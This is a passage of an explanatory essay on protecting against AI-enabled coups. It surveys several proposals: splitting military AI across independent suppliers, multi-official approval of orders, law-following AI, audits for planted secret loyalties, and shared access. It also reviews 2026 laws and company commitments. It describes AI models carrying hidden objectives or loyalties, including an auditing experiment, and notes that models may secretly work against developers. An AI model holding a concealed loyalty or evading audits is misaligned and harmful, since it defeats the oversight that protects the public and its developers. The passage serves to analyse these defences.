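Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups proposes dividing control of AI in a similar way, but to protect everyone else from the person in charge. For example, armed forces should build their systems with AI from several independent developers. Suppose a plotter has a 5% chance of planting a secret loyalty in any one supplier's AI. If an army has a single supplier, there is a 5% risk that all its machines are loyal to him. If it uses three equal suppliers and he needs two of them to succeed, the risk falls to 0.7%, provided the suppliers don't share code or staff. The chance that at least one is compromised rises to 14%, but if only one is, the other two might catch it.

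Having several suppliers would also reduce one pressure to expand, because a government has less need to take over a company that cuts it off if it can switch to another. A determined ruler could remove this safeguard by merging the developers into one national project, perhaps arguing that competition with a foreign rival requires it.

Another proposal would prevent one person from commanding too many military AI systems. Junior officers could each control a small group, so a general would need their cooperation to assemble a large force. Alternatively, large forces could act only if several officials approved the order, and a court could possibly veto it. If five officials each have a 30% chance of approving an illegal order and three must agree, the order has a 16% chance of approval. If the ruler replaces two of them with loyalists, he needs only one of the other three, and the chance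 rises to 66%.

If several people had to approve any use of the machines, the ruler couldn't use them against his allies or foreign governments on his own. This would reassure both groups and give them less reason to strike first. In the three-member junta, it would stop AI from adding to one member's power alone. But approval takes time, and a ruler could cite the risk of a surprise attack to demand exceptions.

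Forethought also proposes training AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. More speculatively, it suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, which would leave only human soldiers to put down a domestic rebellion. Law-following machines could make succession rules much stronger than those Meng studied. When a president's term ended, an army of these machines would start obeying the new president, regardless of the old one's orders.

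AI enforcers trained to follow the law would be less useful against a ruler who can change it. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which allowed Hitler's government to make laws without parliament. Such enforcers might have obeyed him from then on. Forethought adds that some steps towards a coup may be legal, and that it is unclear what a system should do when two sides make contradictory claims about the law.

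Auditors would look for secret loyalties by examining a model's internal workings, training data and training code. They would also keep a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places, so they could tell if someone had altered it. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could only use the model as a customer would, without access to its internals or training data. This is encouraging, but a plotter would try harder to hide the objective than the experimenters did.

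Audits of AI systems would help a ruler as well as the public. If he could be confident that nobody had tampered with his systems, he would have less reason to take over every company that helped make them. He could also use the audits to find and remove any loyalty the systems had to the constitution. He could evade an audit of his own conduct by denying outsiders access or letting his own AI systems carry it out.

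The last proposal is to share access. Forethought thinks most AI that helps with political strategy should be public. Where that would be too dangerous, the developer's employees, independent auditors and representatives of all political parties should still have access. Military AI would stay restricted, and several branches of government would oversee it. If only one office will control the best AI, every faction has a reason to seize that office first. Sharing access weakens this motive. But a president could classify the newest model and give the legislature an older one, which might matter a lot if AI were improving quickly.

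None of these safeguards stops foreign rivals from catching up. They might even slow a country down, so its government would have a reasonable argument for dropping them unless its rivals accepted similar limits that both sides could verify.

### Whether the safeguards would survive

80,000 Hours warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient. Forethought agrees this is a real risk but thinks safeguards would still help. Many people who would take power if it were easy wouldn't work for years to make it possible. A government can't rewrite its contract with a supplier on its own, and officials who have gained a veto will resist losing it. Cheap safeguards are also harder to attack as wasteful.

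This argument is persuasive when a ruler is still fairly weak, because each safeguard he has to remove gives others a chance to stop him. But each success makes the next one easier, as with the encroachments in Svolik's model.

A dispute in early 2026 tested whether AI companies can use contracts to limit what a government does with their models. The US Defense Department wanted Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models, but Anthropic refused to give up its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the department, which OpenAI said contained similar limits. Anthropic went to court. Having several suppliers protects a government from a disloyal one, but it also makes each supplier's refusal less effective because the government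 can turn to another.

### Promises and laws by December 2026

AI developers' own rules deal with concentrated power most directly. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids them to help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, even if Anthropic asks. It compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose refusal to cooperate has stopped such attempts in the past. OpenAI's 2018 charter promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and the company's rules for model behaviour oppose mass surveillance and the erosion of civic participation.

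The companies can rewrite these promises. Anthropic says its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it, and an army would probably want a specialised model. Training also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow its rules, as the incidents of 2026 showed.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research will look for OpenAI models that secretly work against their developers. To help prevent a coup by a company's leader, evaluators would also have to look for models that secretly work for that leader. The evaluators have no legal right to stay if the company ends the arrangement.

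On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures could make it harder for a chief executive to misuse the company's AI. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Its reported terms do not limit a president, and Trump said he would choose the person to oversee it.

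California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It also protects employees who report certain dangers, which could help expose a plot to seize power. However, the Act defines a catastrophe as involving mass casualties or at least a billion dollars of damage, so one person gaining control of a government would not by itself qualify.

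Illinois law requires audits of large AI developers, which companies can't cancel as easily as voluntary ones. But the audits will protect against concentrated power only if the auditors look for secret loyalties and check who can use the strongest models.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to society. It exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the systems a ruler would most need for a coup. Promises to limit concentrated power address the problem more directly than laws like this one do, but the people they are meant to restrain can withdraw them.

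### Whether oversight concentrates power

Any authority strong enough to restrain AI developers might also become dangerous. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of AI development would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to build the most capable models. He preferred to keep models open so that the rest of society could use them to defend itself.

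Forethought has a similar worry about merging all American AI development into a single project. Nobody outside the project would know enough about how loyalties can be hidden in AI to check its systems, and the project's own checks might rely on AI that already had a hidden loyalty. It would have no competitors and so less reason to share its best models. Every part of the government would depend on the same systems, with the same hidden faults. Forethought advises against centralisation but makes an exception if it is necessary to reduce other risks, because a single project could also slow the race between developers, allow more spending on safety and make models harder to steal.

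One reply to the objection is that overseeing AI differs from controlling it. An auditor who can inspect a model but can't use it gains little power, and the power to veto an attack doesn't let an official order one. Forethought proposes dividing oversight among legislative committees, courts and, ideally, allied countries. Even if governments approved only one project to train the most advanced models, several organisations could sell access to them.

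Power might still be concentrated without oversight, because a few companies already own most of the world's AI computing capacity and their leaders would make the decisions instead. Open models spread power more widely, but they also give dangerous capabilities to anyone who wants them, and they have so far trailed the best closed models by months.

These replies work well for audits and shared vetoes, but less well for a regulator that decides who may develop AI at all. By refusing licences to everyone except a favoured company, it could create the monopoly it was supposed to prevent, even if it never ran a model itself. Courts could review its decisions, and a separate body could carry out the inspections. Neither would help much if the same president had appointed the regulator, the inspectors and most of the judges.
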